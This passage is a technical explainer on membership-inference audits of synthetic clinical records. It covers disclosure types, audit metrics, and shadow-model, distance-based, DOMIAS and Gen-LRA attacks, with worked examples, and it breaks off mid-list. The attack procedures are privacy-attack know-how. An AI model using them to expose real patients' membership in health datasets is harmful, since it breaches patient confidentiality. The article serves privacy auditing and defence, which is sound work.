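# Membership-Inference Audits of Synthetic Clinical Records

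## What are synthetic clinical records, and what does it mean to leak membership?

Synthetic clinical records are artificial patient records generated by a computer model trained on the records of real patients. They may be table rows, sequences of hospital visits or free-text notes, and none belongs to a real person. Hospitals and health agencies publish them because real records are slow and difficult to obtain. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports waits of months for data access and success rates between 0% and 58% among meta-analysis projects that sought data. Researchers can already use synthetic datasets from the US National COVID Cohort Collaborative, the UK's Clinical Practice Research Datalink and the French public health insurance system, among others.

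A synthetic dataset may be unsafe to publish even though none of its rows belongs to a real person. If the model that generated it learned details of individual patients along with the general patterns, its output can contain traces of those details. A membership-inference audit looks for these traces before release. The data holder, who knows whose records were used in training, takes the role of an attacker and tries to distinguish those people (the members) from people whose records were not used (the non-members).

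### How a generator makes records

Much of the research uses diagnosis codes. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to arrange these codes in electronic health records (EHRs). A flattened record is a single row per patient, with a column for each code that holds either yes or no, or a count of how often the code appeared. A sequential record keeps the visits in order, each with its own list of codes. Flattening loses the timing, so the row can show that a patient had both diabetes and kidney failure, but not which came first.

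The generator is the model that learns from these records. Training adjusts it until what it produces resembles the real data, and after that its owner can draw as many new records from it as they like. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, survey the main families:

- A Bayesian network treats the table as a graph whose links join columns that depend on each other, estimates how often combinations of linked values occur, and fills in a new patient column by column. PrivBayes, which adds random noise to those frequencies for privacy, is a common baseline.
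- A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two neural networks against each other, one inventing records from random noise and the other trying to tell them from real ones; CTGAN is the standard version for tables.
- A variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it, so that decoding random numbers yields new records. TVAE is the tabular example.
- A diffusion model, such as TabDDPM, adds noise to real records step by step, learns to undo each step, and then makes new records by starting from pure noise.
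- A language model writes a record out as a string of symbols and predicts each one from those before it, which is how GReaT turns a pretrained text model into a source of table rows.

Most of these have clinical versions. *SynEHR* (2026) lists medGAN among the GANs, ScoEHR among the diffusion models and HALO, which generates whole patient histories, among the language models. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal point out in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) that the field has lately been moving towards language models, because a model that predicts one clinical event after another handles histories of different lengths well. But like a chatbot, such a model may continue a real patient's history from memory when given the start of it.

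No family of generators is clearly best. In *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) ran 11 generators on nine datasets, most of them medical, and scored the results on 33 metrics. The largest pattern in the scores was a trade-off between privacy and both usefulness and closeness to the real data. Closeness also varies across diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues kept all 6,955 diagnosis codes of the older ICD-9 system, which researchers often merge into 1,071 broader categories, and every generator they tested did much worse on the rarest codes.

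One well-understood cause of leakage is overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training data better than fresh data from the same source. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) showed that overfitting in predictive models is enough to let an attacker infer membership. The paper also showed that overfitting is not the only cause, by constructing a malicious training procedure whose models overfit hardly more than normally trained ones but still revealed exactly who was in the training set.

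### Three kinds of disclosure

Statisticians who publish official data have long distinguished between identity, attribute and membership disclosure. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on disclosure risk in synthetic data, starts from the same distinction.

Identity disclosure means linking a record to a specific person. It is the classic risk with de-identified real data, where every row belongs to a real person. The *RAPID* paper rates this risk as typically low for fully synthetic data. Still, a synthetic record can match a real one on quasi-identifiers, which are attributes such as age, sex and postcode that together can identify a person. The article *Reconciling public health common good and individual privacy* counts such a match as a form of identity disclosure, since an observer who recognises the patient may learn something new from the remaining columns. Those columns may be wrong, however,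 so the observer may also come to believe something false.

Attribute disclosure means inferring a sensitive fact about someone from facts the attacker already has. An attacker who knows a colleague's age, job and weight could fit a prediction model to the synthetic data and use it to infer a likely diagnosis.

Membership disclosure means learning that a person's record was in the generator's training data. The attacker starts with real information about the person, called the target record, so the plausible attackers are those who already hold such information. *The Data Sharing Paradox of Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a patient's health insurance company.

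### When membership gives something away

Knowing that someone is in a dataset reveals whatever the people in it have in common. If an employer discovers that a job applicant was in training data from an addiction clinic, the employer learns that the applicant was treated for addiction, even without seeing a diagnosis. If the data came from a large general hospital, the employer learns only that the applicant was once a patient there, which may be true of many local residents.

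How much a membership leak reveals depends on whose records were used for training. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, trained generators on records from the University of Washington and from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The Washington data covered 188,743 people who had visited the health system over twelve years, so finding someone among them reveals little more than a medical visit. The Vanderbilt data covered 20,499 people who had all tested positive for COVID-19, so finding someone among them also reveals that test result.

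US law makes nearly the same distinction. The eCFR's *§ 2.13 Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, a federal rule on addiction treatment records, requires a facility publicly identified as treating only substance use disorders to have a person's written consent or a court order before acknowledging that they are a patient. Other facilities may acknowledge it if doing so does not reveal a substance use disorder. The rule covers staff answering enquiries, but anyone who can infer membership from a synthetic dataset can learn that someone is a patient without asking.

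Whether membership reveals a diagnosis depends on whom the attacker targets, as Pilgram and colleagues explain with a dataset of people with HIV. Finding a target in the training data reveals no diagnosis if the attacker already knows that all the targets have HIV, but it does if the targets are all the young people in a city. They found that auditors often simulate the attacker who already knows the diagnosis while warning about the one who does not. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, count it as an improper disclosure even if an attacker learns only that someone took part in an HIV study. They also knew of no real-world membership attack on a synthetic dataset at the time, so the case for auditing rests on what attacks could do and on what regulators can be expected to accept.

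One reason for a general hospital to test for membership leaks, even where membership itself reveals little, is that they can be an early sign of other privacy problems. Yeom and colleagues showed that if an attacker can infer an attribute better for people in the training data than for people outside it, the attacker can use that ability to infer membership too. They found no comparable result in the other direction. In this sense, membership is easier to leak than attributes.

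### What the data teach about everyone

Some harm to patients does not depend on whether their records were used. Cynthia Dwork's *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after an analysis of a dataset shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums go up whether or not she was in the dataset. The finding harms her, though it may also help her if she quits. Similarly, if an insurer learns from synthetic records that smoking raises heart risk, the records are serving their purpose as medical data.

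For an audit, privacy concerns what outsiders can learn about Mary only because her record was included. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon makes the limit stricter.

The same distinction applies to attribute inference, where accurate predictions are easily mistaken for a leak. Suppose a model fitted to synthetic data predicts heart disease correctly for 80% of members. If it is also right for 80% of non-members, it has learned general patterns of heart disease and nothing about the members in particular. If it is right for only 65% of non-members, the extra 15 points need explaining. Pilgram and colleagues recommend measuring attribute disclosure against such a non-member baseline, and also requiring that the prediction for members be good in absolute terms. A release might still hurt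 non-members, for example by exposing a stigmatising pattern in a whole community, but they regard that as a matter for a broader ethical review, which privacy metrics cannot replace.

### A clinic with 10,000 patients

Suppose a clinic trains a generator on the records of 10,000 patients and wants to publish the synthetic records it produces. To audit the release, the clinic also needs 10,000 similar people whose records the generator never saw. If these non-members were ten years younger on average, an attack could sort the two groups by age and look successful even though the synthetic data had leaked nothing. A common way to avoid this is to split the real records at random before training and hold one part back.

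The attack gives each of the 20,000 people a score, which is higher the more the evidence points to membership. The score might come from the distance to the nearest synthetic record, or from shadow models, copies of the generator that the attacker trains on other people's records to learn what membership looks like. The clinic then chooses a threshold and labels everyone above it a member. Suppose this is the outcome:

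| | Labelled member | Labelled non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 members | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 non-members | 4,500 | 5,500 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom the attack labels as members, here 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom it labels as members, here 45%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here (6,000 + 5,500) / 20,000, or 57.5%. Tossing a coin would get about 50%. Advantage is TPR minus FPR, here 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect inference. Because the two groups are the same size, advantage also equals twice the accuracy minus one (2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15).

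All of these numbers depend on the threshold. If the clinic labelled only the highest scorers as members, it might pick out 1,500 members and 900 non-members, giving a TPR of 15%, an FPR of 9% and an accuracy of 53%. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0.58 means that the member scores higher in 58 million of the 100 million possible pairs of a member and a non-member.

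Yeom and colleagues define advantage through a game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker, who has access to the model, must guess which it was. Knowing the population does not help, because both kinds of record come from it, and a smoker with heart disease is equally typical of both. Any advantage has to come through the model, so a lesson about the population, like the one that raised Mary's premiums, adds nothing to it.

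The test uses equal numbers of members and non-members for convenience, but an outside attacker would rarely face an even split. If the clinic's patients come from a population of 200,000, only one person in 20 is a member. If the attack in the table were run on all 200,000 people, it would label 6,000 members and 85,500 non-members as members. About 6.6% of the people it labelled would really be members, against 5% for names drawn at random. El Emam and colleagues simulated attacks on four population datasets and found that a half-and-half test can badly misestimate an attacker's F1 score, which combines the share of labelled people who are members with the share of members the attack finds. For F1, they advise matching the share of members in the test to the share of the population in the real data. TPR, FPR, advantage and AUC do not depend on the mix, so a clinic that reports those can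 keep its groups equal.

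## How does a shadow-model attack test a synthetic dataset?

A shadow-model attack is one way to get the score that the clinic's audit needed for each person. The attacker makes many practice releases, some from training data that include the target record and some from training data that leave it out, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the real release. Researchers first used this method against predictive models. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) adapted it to published synthetic tables in *Synthetic Data*, and later attacks of this type build on their version.

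### The membership game

Stadler and colleagues adapt the coin-flip game of Yeom and colleagues to published datasets. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a target record and shows it to the data holder.
2. The data holder draws n − 1 other records at random from the population and tosses a secret coin. On heads, the target joins them as the last record. On tails, a different random person does.
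3. The data holder trains the generator on these n records and samples one synthetic dataset of m records from it.
4. The attacker sees the synthetic dataset and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker's advantage is again TPR minus FPR, but here the rates are calculated over many rounds with the same target. In the full version of the game, the data holder sometimes releases the real data instead, for comparison. The attacker can then look up the target and always win, so the advantage is 1. Stadler and colleagues call the difference between the two advantages the privacy gain. If the attacker's advantage with the synthetic data is 0.2, publishing them instead of the real data gives a privacy gain of 0.8.

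The clinic trained one generator and attacked 20,000 people, whereas this game has a single target and the data holder trains a new generator on newly drawn records in every round. The result is the target patient's risk, averaged over all the datasets that patient might have been part of. However, a hospital publishes one dataset, and the patient may stand out more in it than in most others. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) proposes keeping the dataset fixed and varying only the model's random starting weights. Measured against this test, the averaged game wrongly classed a substantial number of records as low risk.

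The result also depends on which record replaces the target when the coin lands tails. Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, found that Stadler and colleagues had run the game with member and non-member datasets from different distributions. The non-member test datasets also contained no outliers, meaning records with rare or extreme values. An attacker could therefore win by detecting that some outlier was present, without showing that it was the target. When Sarmin and colleagues added representative outliers to the non-member datasets, the attacker's success fell significantly. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing both kinds of dataset from the same population.

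### The attack as an algorithm

To play the game well, the attacker needs the target's full record, the generator's training procedure, the sizes n and m, and reference data, which are real records from a similar population. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Draw a training set of n records from the reference data.
2. Train a shadow generator on it, sample several synthetic datasets of m records, and label them "out".
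3. Add the target to the same training set, train another shadow generator, sample again, and label these datasets "in".
4. Repeat with new training sets.
5. Reduce every synthetic dataset to a short list of numbers, called features.
6. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features.
7. Compute the same features from the real release and read off the classifier's guess.

Stadler and colleagues used 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records per dataset, 10,000 reference records and ten shadow models. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

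Step 5 is necessary because a synthetic table holds thousands of values, most of which have nothing to do with the target. Stadler and colleagues tried three sets of features: simple summary statistics such as column means, histograms that record how often each value occurs in a column, and correlations between pairs of columns. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, an open-source toolbox for attacking synthetic data, added a set aimed at the target itself. They pick a random subset S of the columns and compute

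Q(S) = (synthetic records that match the target on every column in S) / m

For a 34-year-old woman with gout, one feature might be the share of synthetic records that describe women, and another might be the share that describe 34-year-olds with gout. The attacker computes many such shares.

Houssiau and colleagues tested this on UK census records with MST, a generator that adds noise for privacy. Their attacker knew 499 of the 500 training records and had to decide which of two candidates was the last one. Matching counts gave an AUC of 0.70, against 0.63 for the attack of Stadler and colleagues. But correlations worked best when Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, ran a modified version of TAPAS against their company's generator, with 1,000 shadow models and two unusual target records. Correlations gave an AUC of 0.635,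 against about 0.58 to 0.60 for the more elaborate attacks built on matching counts. An audit that uses only one set of features can therefore miss a leak that another set would detect.

According to Stadler and colleagues, a feature helps the attacker only if the target's presence noticeably changes it in the real data and the generator preserves that change in the synthetic data.

### A rare diagnosis, with invented numbers

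Suppose the target is a man with a metabolic disorder that one person in 2,000 has. A hospital trains a very simple generator on 1,000 patients and publishes 1,000 synthetic ones. The generator gives each diagnosis to synthetic patients at the rate found in the training data. If the training data contain one case, each synthetic patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the disorder. The release then contains one case on average, but about 37% of the time it contains none.

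The attacker trains 1,000 shadow generators without the target and 1,000 with him, samples one dataset from each, and counts the synthetic patients who have the disorder:

| Synthetic patients with the disorder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target left out | 729 | 134 | 79 | 58 |
| Target included | 268 | 318 | 213 | 201 |

The top row is not all zeros because other patients with the disorder sometimes appear in the training sets. A classifier that has only this count will learn to predict "in" whenever it is at least one. That prediction is right for 732 of the 1,000 datasets with the target and wrong for 271 of the 1,000 without him, so the advantage is 0.46. If the real release contains two patients with the disorder, it has the same count as 292 practice datasets, 213 of which included the target. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50% should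 now put it at about 73%.

By contrast, a target whose only diagnosis is high blood pressure shares it with 300 of every 1,000 patients. Including him raises the expected count of that diagnosis by less than one, while chance typically moves the count by about 20 from one release to the next, so no classifier could find him from this feature. In experiments by Stadler and colleagues, randomly chosen targets were similarly close to perfectly protected, while several outliers were exposed.

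Counting matches across several columns is useful because a combination of values can be rare even when each value is common. Many patients are under 30 and many have gout, but few patients under 30 have gout. A generator that fills in each column independently should lose such combinations, along with the evidence they carry that the target was in the training data. Yet Stadler and colleagues found that even such a generator left some targets vulnerable to the correlation-based attack, so a generator's design is not a reliable guide to what it leaks.

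If the attack relies on rare values, removing them should weaken it. To test this, Sidorenko and Tiwald replaced rare categories with a placeholder or with more common values before training, and clipped extreme numbers. The AUC of their best attack fell from 0.635 to about 0.50.

### Why a classifier is easier to attack

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models to attack classifiers. A classifier takes a record and returns a probability for each possible answer, and it often returns more confident probabilities for records it was trained on. The attacker trains shadow classifiers on similar data, then queries each one with its own training records and an equal number of records it has not seen. The attacker uses the resulting probabilities to train a second model to distinguish training records from unseen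 ones. To test a target record, the attacker then needs to query the real classifier only once.

One test of the attack used hospital discharge records from Texas. Google's online training service built a model from 10,000 records to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one, and the researchers attacked it using ten shadow models. The model was right for 66% of the patients it had trained on and 51% of others, a clear sign of overfitting. The attack was tested on equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members, so about half of the records in a random selection would be members. Of the records the attack labelled as members, more than 60% were members for most procedures, more than 70% for half of them and more than 85% for over 20.

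A synthetic dataset is harder to attack than a model because the attacker cannot query it about the target. With the Texas model, the attacker submitted a patient's record and got back 100 probabilities about that patient. An attacker who has only a synthetic dataset must find the influence of one record on a whole table. Stadler and colleagues point out that random sampling adds uncertainty and that the attacker has only one table to examine.

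The attacker also gets fewer training examples from each shadow model. In the Texas test, each shadow classifier produced 20,000 labelled examples, one for each of its 10,000 training records and one for each of 10,000 other records, so ten classifiers produced 200,000. In the attack by Stadler and colleagues, each synthetic dataset provides only one example.

### What the attacker must know

Houssiau and colleagues sort attackers by their knowledge of the generator. A no-box attacker has only the synthetic data. A black-box attacker knows the training procedure exactly and can run it on any dataset. A white-box attacker also has the trained model's internal parameters. Houssiau and colleagues add an uncertain-box attacker, who knows the general method but not all its settings. Shadow modelling requires at least uncertain-box knowledge, because the attacker has to train copies of the generator.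 The terms vary between papers. Cormode and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can draw as many records as they like from the trained generator, rather than run its training procedure.

Some researchers doubt that real attackers know this much. *Finding Connections* (2026), a paper about synthetic databases with several linked tables, argues that data holders usually publish only the synthetic data. On this view, data holders can defeat a shadow-model attack by keeping the generator's details secret. *Synth-MIA* (2025), which presents a rival toolbox, calls TAPAS's assumptions unrealistic because TAPAS needs the generator's architecture and training settings. Houssiau and colleagues defend the black-box assumption as good security practice.

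The objection matters less for an audit than for predicting what outsiders will do. A hospital testing its own release already has the generator and can hold back some real records as reference data. If the attack succeeds, the synthetic data contain a trace of the target, and keeping the method secret would make that trace harder to find without removing it. However, the hospital cannot conclude that anyone who downloads the file could carry out the same attack.

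### Synthetic data in place of reference data

Guepin, Meeus and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic is all you need*, asked whether the attacker could do without real reference data, which for medical records are hard to come by. Their attacker builds the shadow training sets out of synthetic records instead. They attacked ten vulnerable records in each of two census datasets, used two generators, and trained 2,000 shadow models for each target. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average accuracies, using matching counts as features, were:

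| What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real reference data | 77.1% |
| Unlimited samples from the trained generator | 65.5% |
| Only the published synthetic dataset | 62.8% |

The attacker in the last row still knows which type of generator produced the data, and trains a new generator on the release to get more records. All the targets were records that stand far from their neighbours, so the figures don't measure the risk to typical people. Even so, the attack reached 62.8% accuracy with no real records except the target's own, which weakens the argument that a hospital is safe as long as nobody else holds similar data.

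Guepin and colleagues blame most of the lost accuracy on what they call double counting. If the target was in the original data, the published synthetic records already carry a trace of that person. The attacker then builds all the shadow training sets from these records and adds the target to half of them. The classifier therefore learns to tell one trace from two, instead of learning to detect whether there is any trace at all. To measure the effect, the researchers gave the attacker synthetic records from a generator trained without the target, and average accuracy rose to 85.8%. A real attacker could not do this without the data holder's help, so the figure is an upper limit that future attacks might approach.

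Papers also use the name "shadow-model attack" for a weaker design. Stibbe and colleagues describe one against PromptEHR, a generator of hospital visit sequences. The attacker trains a single model on the synthetic records to predict each visit from the visits before it, then uses this model to measure how improbable each real record is. A classifier uses that measurement to guess whether the record is a member. The classifier is trained to separate synthetic records from held-out real records, but it is tested on separating members from non-members. The AUC was 0.505. Because the classifier had no examples of members to learn from, its failure is weak evidence about what the full attack would have found.

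### The cost in trained models

The main practical obstacle is the number of generators that must be trained. With real reference data, Guepin and colleagues needed 2,000 shadow generators, plus 100 more to test the attack, for a single target record. Without reference data, the shadow generators have to be specific to each release, so the full test would take 2,000 for each of the 100 test generators, or 200,000 per target. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) trained a generator 1,200 times for each shadow-model attack. If one training run takes an hour, checking one patient would take 50 days of computing.

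The attack also needs far more data than the generator was trained on. Scassola and colleagues needed 20 to 74 times as many extra records as the generator's training set contained. They note that *Achilles' Heels* (2023), a paper on finding vulnerable targets, used 75,000 records in total to attack generators trained on 1,000. At the same ratio, a clinic with 10,000 patients would need 750,000 records. This is why so many published tests use training sets of about 1,000 records, far smaller than most hospital datasets.

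The full attack is impractical for some data holders. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that releases synthetic versions of billions of records and refreshes them every week. Training hundreds of extra generators before each release would delay the data so long that it would lose much of its value.

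### Cheaper versions

Training a single classifier for all targets reduces the computation an attack needs. *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) splits its shadow data at random 100 times, trains a generator on each split, and pools the results. Each feature list describes one record in relation to one synthetic dataset, so every shadow generator provides many labelled examples, as in the attacks on classifiers. The number of shadow generators needed therefore no longer grows with the number of patients. However, the classifier learns general signs of membership and may miss signs specific to one patient.

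*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025), an attack designed for diffusion models, also pools its examples. It relies on the idea that a record's values are easier to predict if the generator has memorised that record. For each column of a synthetic table, the attacker trains a model to predict that column from the others. The attacker then hides the target record's values one at a time, predicts each from the rest of the record, and notes the errors. For a patient, this might mean predicting length of stay from diagnosis, age and ward, then diagnosis from everything else. A classifier learns from shadow generators which pattern of errors goes with membership. German and colleagues call the attack model-agnostic, but their attacker knows the generator's architecture and has similar data for training the shadow generators.

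The experiment used 30 trained copies of each generator, 25 to build the attack and five to test it. The attack's highest AUC was 0.599, against ClavaDDPM, a generator for linked tables. At a threshold that wrongly labelled 10% of non-members as members, it found 22.0% of the members. Against TabDDPM its AUC was 0.562, while a rival attack that trains new diffusion models on the released data reportedly reached 0.630.

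The attack also came second in one track of a public competition, where it found 20.0% of members at the same false positive rate. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), the competition's report, reports 71 participants and more than 700 submissions across four tracks. At those rates, if one person in 20 is a member, as in the population around the clinic, fewer than one in ten of the people the attack labels as members would actually be members.

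ReMIA, the method of Scassola and colleagues, needs only two generators and no separate reference data because it tests whether an attacker can tell which of two training groups a record came from. The data holder splits the real records into two groups and trains one generator on each, producing two synthetic datasets. The attacker trains a classifier to tell these datasets apart, deliberately overfitting it until its AUC on the synthetic records reaches 0.99, and then uses it to sort the real records into their original groups. If the generators learned only general patterns, the synthetic datasets don't reveal which group a person belonged to, and the classifier's AUC on the real records stays near 0.5.

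As a positive control (a test on data known to leak), the researchers built a fake generator that copied a known share of its training records into its output. ReMIA's score rose with the share of copied records and stayed close to the highest value any membership attack could reach.

They then compared ReMIA with full shadow-model attacks on the Adult dataset, a US census table. They ran the full attack twice for each generator, on a typical record and on the most unusual one they could find:

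| Generator | ReMIA | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SynthPop | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| CTGAN | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

For typical records, ReMIA comes close to the full attack with a tiny fraction of the computation. For unusual records, its AUC was on average 16 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100, across all the datasets and generators compared. The two attacks also rank generators differently. The rank correlation between them was 0.64 for typical records but only 0.17 for unusual ones, which was not statistically significant. A hospital could use ReMIA to compare how much several generators leak about ordinary patients, but it could not conclude from a low score that its most unusual patient is safe.

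## Which attacks do without shadow models, and what do they miss?

Data holders who test a release usually compare the real and synthetic records directly, without training shadow models, mainly to save time. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* reports that a shadow-model attack on a 20-core computer took about 5 to 21 hours to assess ten people, depending on the generator and the dataset. The paper's method assessed between 48,000 and 278,000 records in under 15 minutes on the same processor, after a one-off calculation of 30 to 90 minutes.

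Direct comparisons are also no-box attacks, although some need reference data. They are therefore closer to what a stranger could do with a downloaded file.

### Distance to the nearest synthetic record

The simplest attack assumes that a generator that has memorised a patient will produce someone very like them. For a target record x and a synthetic dataset S, the score is

score(x) = − (smallest distance between x and any record in S)

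The minus sign gives closer matches a higher score. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), a paper on auditing generators, turns each category into a yes/no column and measures straight-line distance. It notes that many software libraries and companies use this distance as a rule of thumb for privacy.

A variant counts neighbours instead. The attacker chooses a radius and calculates the share of synthetic records within that distance of the target record. This share depends less on a single chance match, but the attacker has to guess a suitable radius.

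Neither score distinguishes memorised records from common ones. A 70-year-old man with high blood pressure has many close neighbours in any realistic synthetic dataset, even if the generator wasn't trained on his record, while a 24-year-old woman with a rare disorder may have none even if it was trained on hers. The attacks therefore tend to label typical patients as members and miss unusual patients who are members.

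The result also depends on how the attacker measures distance, for example on whether a different diagnosis counts for more than a ten-year difference in age. Pilgram and colleagues found in a simulation that the estimated membership risk fell, on average, as they used more columns, so comparing complete records may not be the most cautious choice. Columns that contain no evidence that the target was in the training data dilute the signal from those that do.

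### The partitioning method and its F1 score

The partitioning method turns the distance attack into a test that a data holder can run. El Emam and colleagues describe it as the most common way to estimate membership disclosure in practice:

1. Split the real records at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the generator on the training set and produce the synthetic data.
3. Build an attack set that mixes training records with held-out ones.
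4. For each record in the attack set, count the columns in which it differs from its nearest synthetic record.
5. Label the record a member if that number is at or below a threshold. El Emam and colleagues used five columns.
6. Compare the labels with the truth and calculate the F1 score.

The two parts of F1 are precision (the share of labelled people who are members) and recall (the true positive rate). Only precision depends on the make-up of the attack set, because adding non-members adds false alarms. The attack on the clinic with 10,000 patients, which found 60% of members and wrongly labelled 45% of non-members, gives these results:

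| | Half the attack set are members | 5% of the attack set are members |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 57% | 6.6% |
| F1 | 0.585 | 0.118 |
| F1 from calling everyone a member | 0.667 | 0.095 |

The same attack scores worse than a naive guess in one column and slightly better in the other. Neither F1 score means much without the naive score, and Pilgram and colleagues recommend always reporting F1 relative to a naive guess.

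To match a real attack, El Emam and colleagues set the share of members in the test set at n/N, where n is the number of training records and N is the size of the population they came from. This is the share an attacker should expect when drawing people at random from that population. In *Evaluating Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data Using Membership Disclosure*, Mosquera and Fang give the example of 5,000 training records from a population of 91,000 COVID-19 cases, where the share is 5.5%. A test set in which half the people are members overestimates the attacker's F1 in this case.

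To allow for the naive guess, El Emam and colleagues use a corrected score:

M = (F1 − F1 of the naive guess) / (1 − F1 of the naive guess)

M is 0 if the attack does only as well as calling everyone a member, and 1 if it is perfect. In synthetic versions of seven cancer trials, M ranged from −1.42 to 0.05, well below the study's acceptable limit of 0.2. A strongly negative value means the matching rule did worse than calling everyone a member, which may reflect a badly chosen threshold as much as safe data.

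M also depends on the choice of population. For a colon cancer trial with 1,543 patients, El Emam and colleagues used the 27,526 participants in similar trials as the population. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* instead used the 1,365,135 people living with colorectal cancer in the United States as the population for a colon cancer dataset. For the same 1,543 patients, the member share would be 5.6% with the smaller population and 0.1% with the larger one. El Emam and colleagues advise using the smaller population when in doubt, because too large a population understates the risk.

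M can be low even when the leak is serious. Suppose an attack on the clinic's data identified 1,000 of its 10,000 patients with no false positives. With a population of 200,000, its F1 would be 0.18 and its M about 0.10, low enough to pass the 0.2 threshold.

### Turning distances into probabilities

The partitioning method treats a record just inside the threshold the same as an exact copy. The kernel-density method replaces the threshold with two smooth curves. One shows how often members lie at each distance from their nearest synthetic record, and the other shows the same for non-members. If d is the target's distance, the score is

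P(member) = members' curve at d / (members' curve at d + non-members' curve at d)

If the odds are even beforehand and members are three times as common as non-members at that distance, the target has a 75% chance of being a member. The data holder fits the curves to 70% of the records, whose membership is known, and tests them on the other 30%.

*Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* tested six generators on four datasets, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 97.5%. The paper also reports that an attack on census data made by TVAE found at least 10% of members at a false positive rate of one in a million, although its overall accuracy was 49.97%. That claim is hard to accept because the test used only about 85,000 non-members, so a single false alarm would give a rate of about 12 in a million. Finding a tenth of the members with almost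 no false alarms would also mean that members and non-members lay at different distances, but the paper's statistical test found no such difference.

Because an outsider does not know who the members are, the paper has a second version of the attack that provisionally treats the records closest to the synthetic data as members. The resulting probability always falls as the distance grows, so it ranks people in the same order as the plain distance score and cannot achieve a higher AUC. This version had better F1 scores than the fixed threshold, but on MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records from Boston, they only approached 0.67, the score from calling everyone a member.

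### Dividing by the density of real people

DOMIAS corrects for how common a record is. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, define its score as

score(x) = density of synthetic records at x / density of reference records at x

DOMIAS scores a person by dividing the density of synthetic records around their record by the density of reference records there. Suppose 300 of 10,000 synthetic records lie close to a man with high blood pressure, as do 297 of 10,000 reference records. His score is 1.01, so the generator produces people like him about as often as they occur in the population. If 6 synthetic records and 2 reference records lie close to a woman with a rare disorder, her score is 3. Counting only synthetic neighbours would rank him far above her, but DOMIAS ranks her higher.

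The ratio also does not depend on the scale used for each column. Replacing length of stay with its logarithm multiplies both densities at a given record by the same factor, which cancels out, but it can change a distance score.

In tests on housing data, DOMIAS beat the earlier attacks it was compared with, and most of the gain came from dividing by the reference density. Van Breugel and colleagues also attacked synthetic records based on about 40,000 heart-failure patients. DOMIAS was much better at finding training-set members in a small group who took a particular type of blood pressure drug than at finding members in general. This group appeared safer than the rest under most of the older attacks.

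DOMIAS's denominator is least reliable for the rare patients the attack is good at finding. If chance had put one reference record near the woman instead of two, her score would have been 6. The attack also needs enough reference data to estimate a density across many columns. The AUCs of all the attacks fell to almost 0.5 as the generator's training set grew. Van Breugel and colleagues say DOMIAS can prove a leak but warn against using it to certify privacy, because a failed attack does not prove that the data are safe.

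Another attack, LOGAN, trains a classifier to separate synthetic records from reference records, then uses its output for the target as the score. A perfect classifier would rank people exactly as DOMIAS does. A real one, however, can learn to detect flaws in the synthetic records, such as impossible combinations of values, which don't indicate who was in the training data. The unsuccessful attack on PromptEHR used a similar classifier.

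### Gen-LRA

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. It checks whether the target lies where synthetic records are unusually dense. Their attack, Gen-LRA, checks whether adding the target to the reference data would make the nearby synthetic records more probable:

1. Estimate the density of the reference data.
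2. Add the target to the reference data and estimate the density again.
3. Find the ten synthetic records closest to the target.
4. At each of the ten, take the logarithm of the new density minus the logarithm of the old one, and add up the results.

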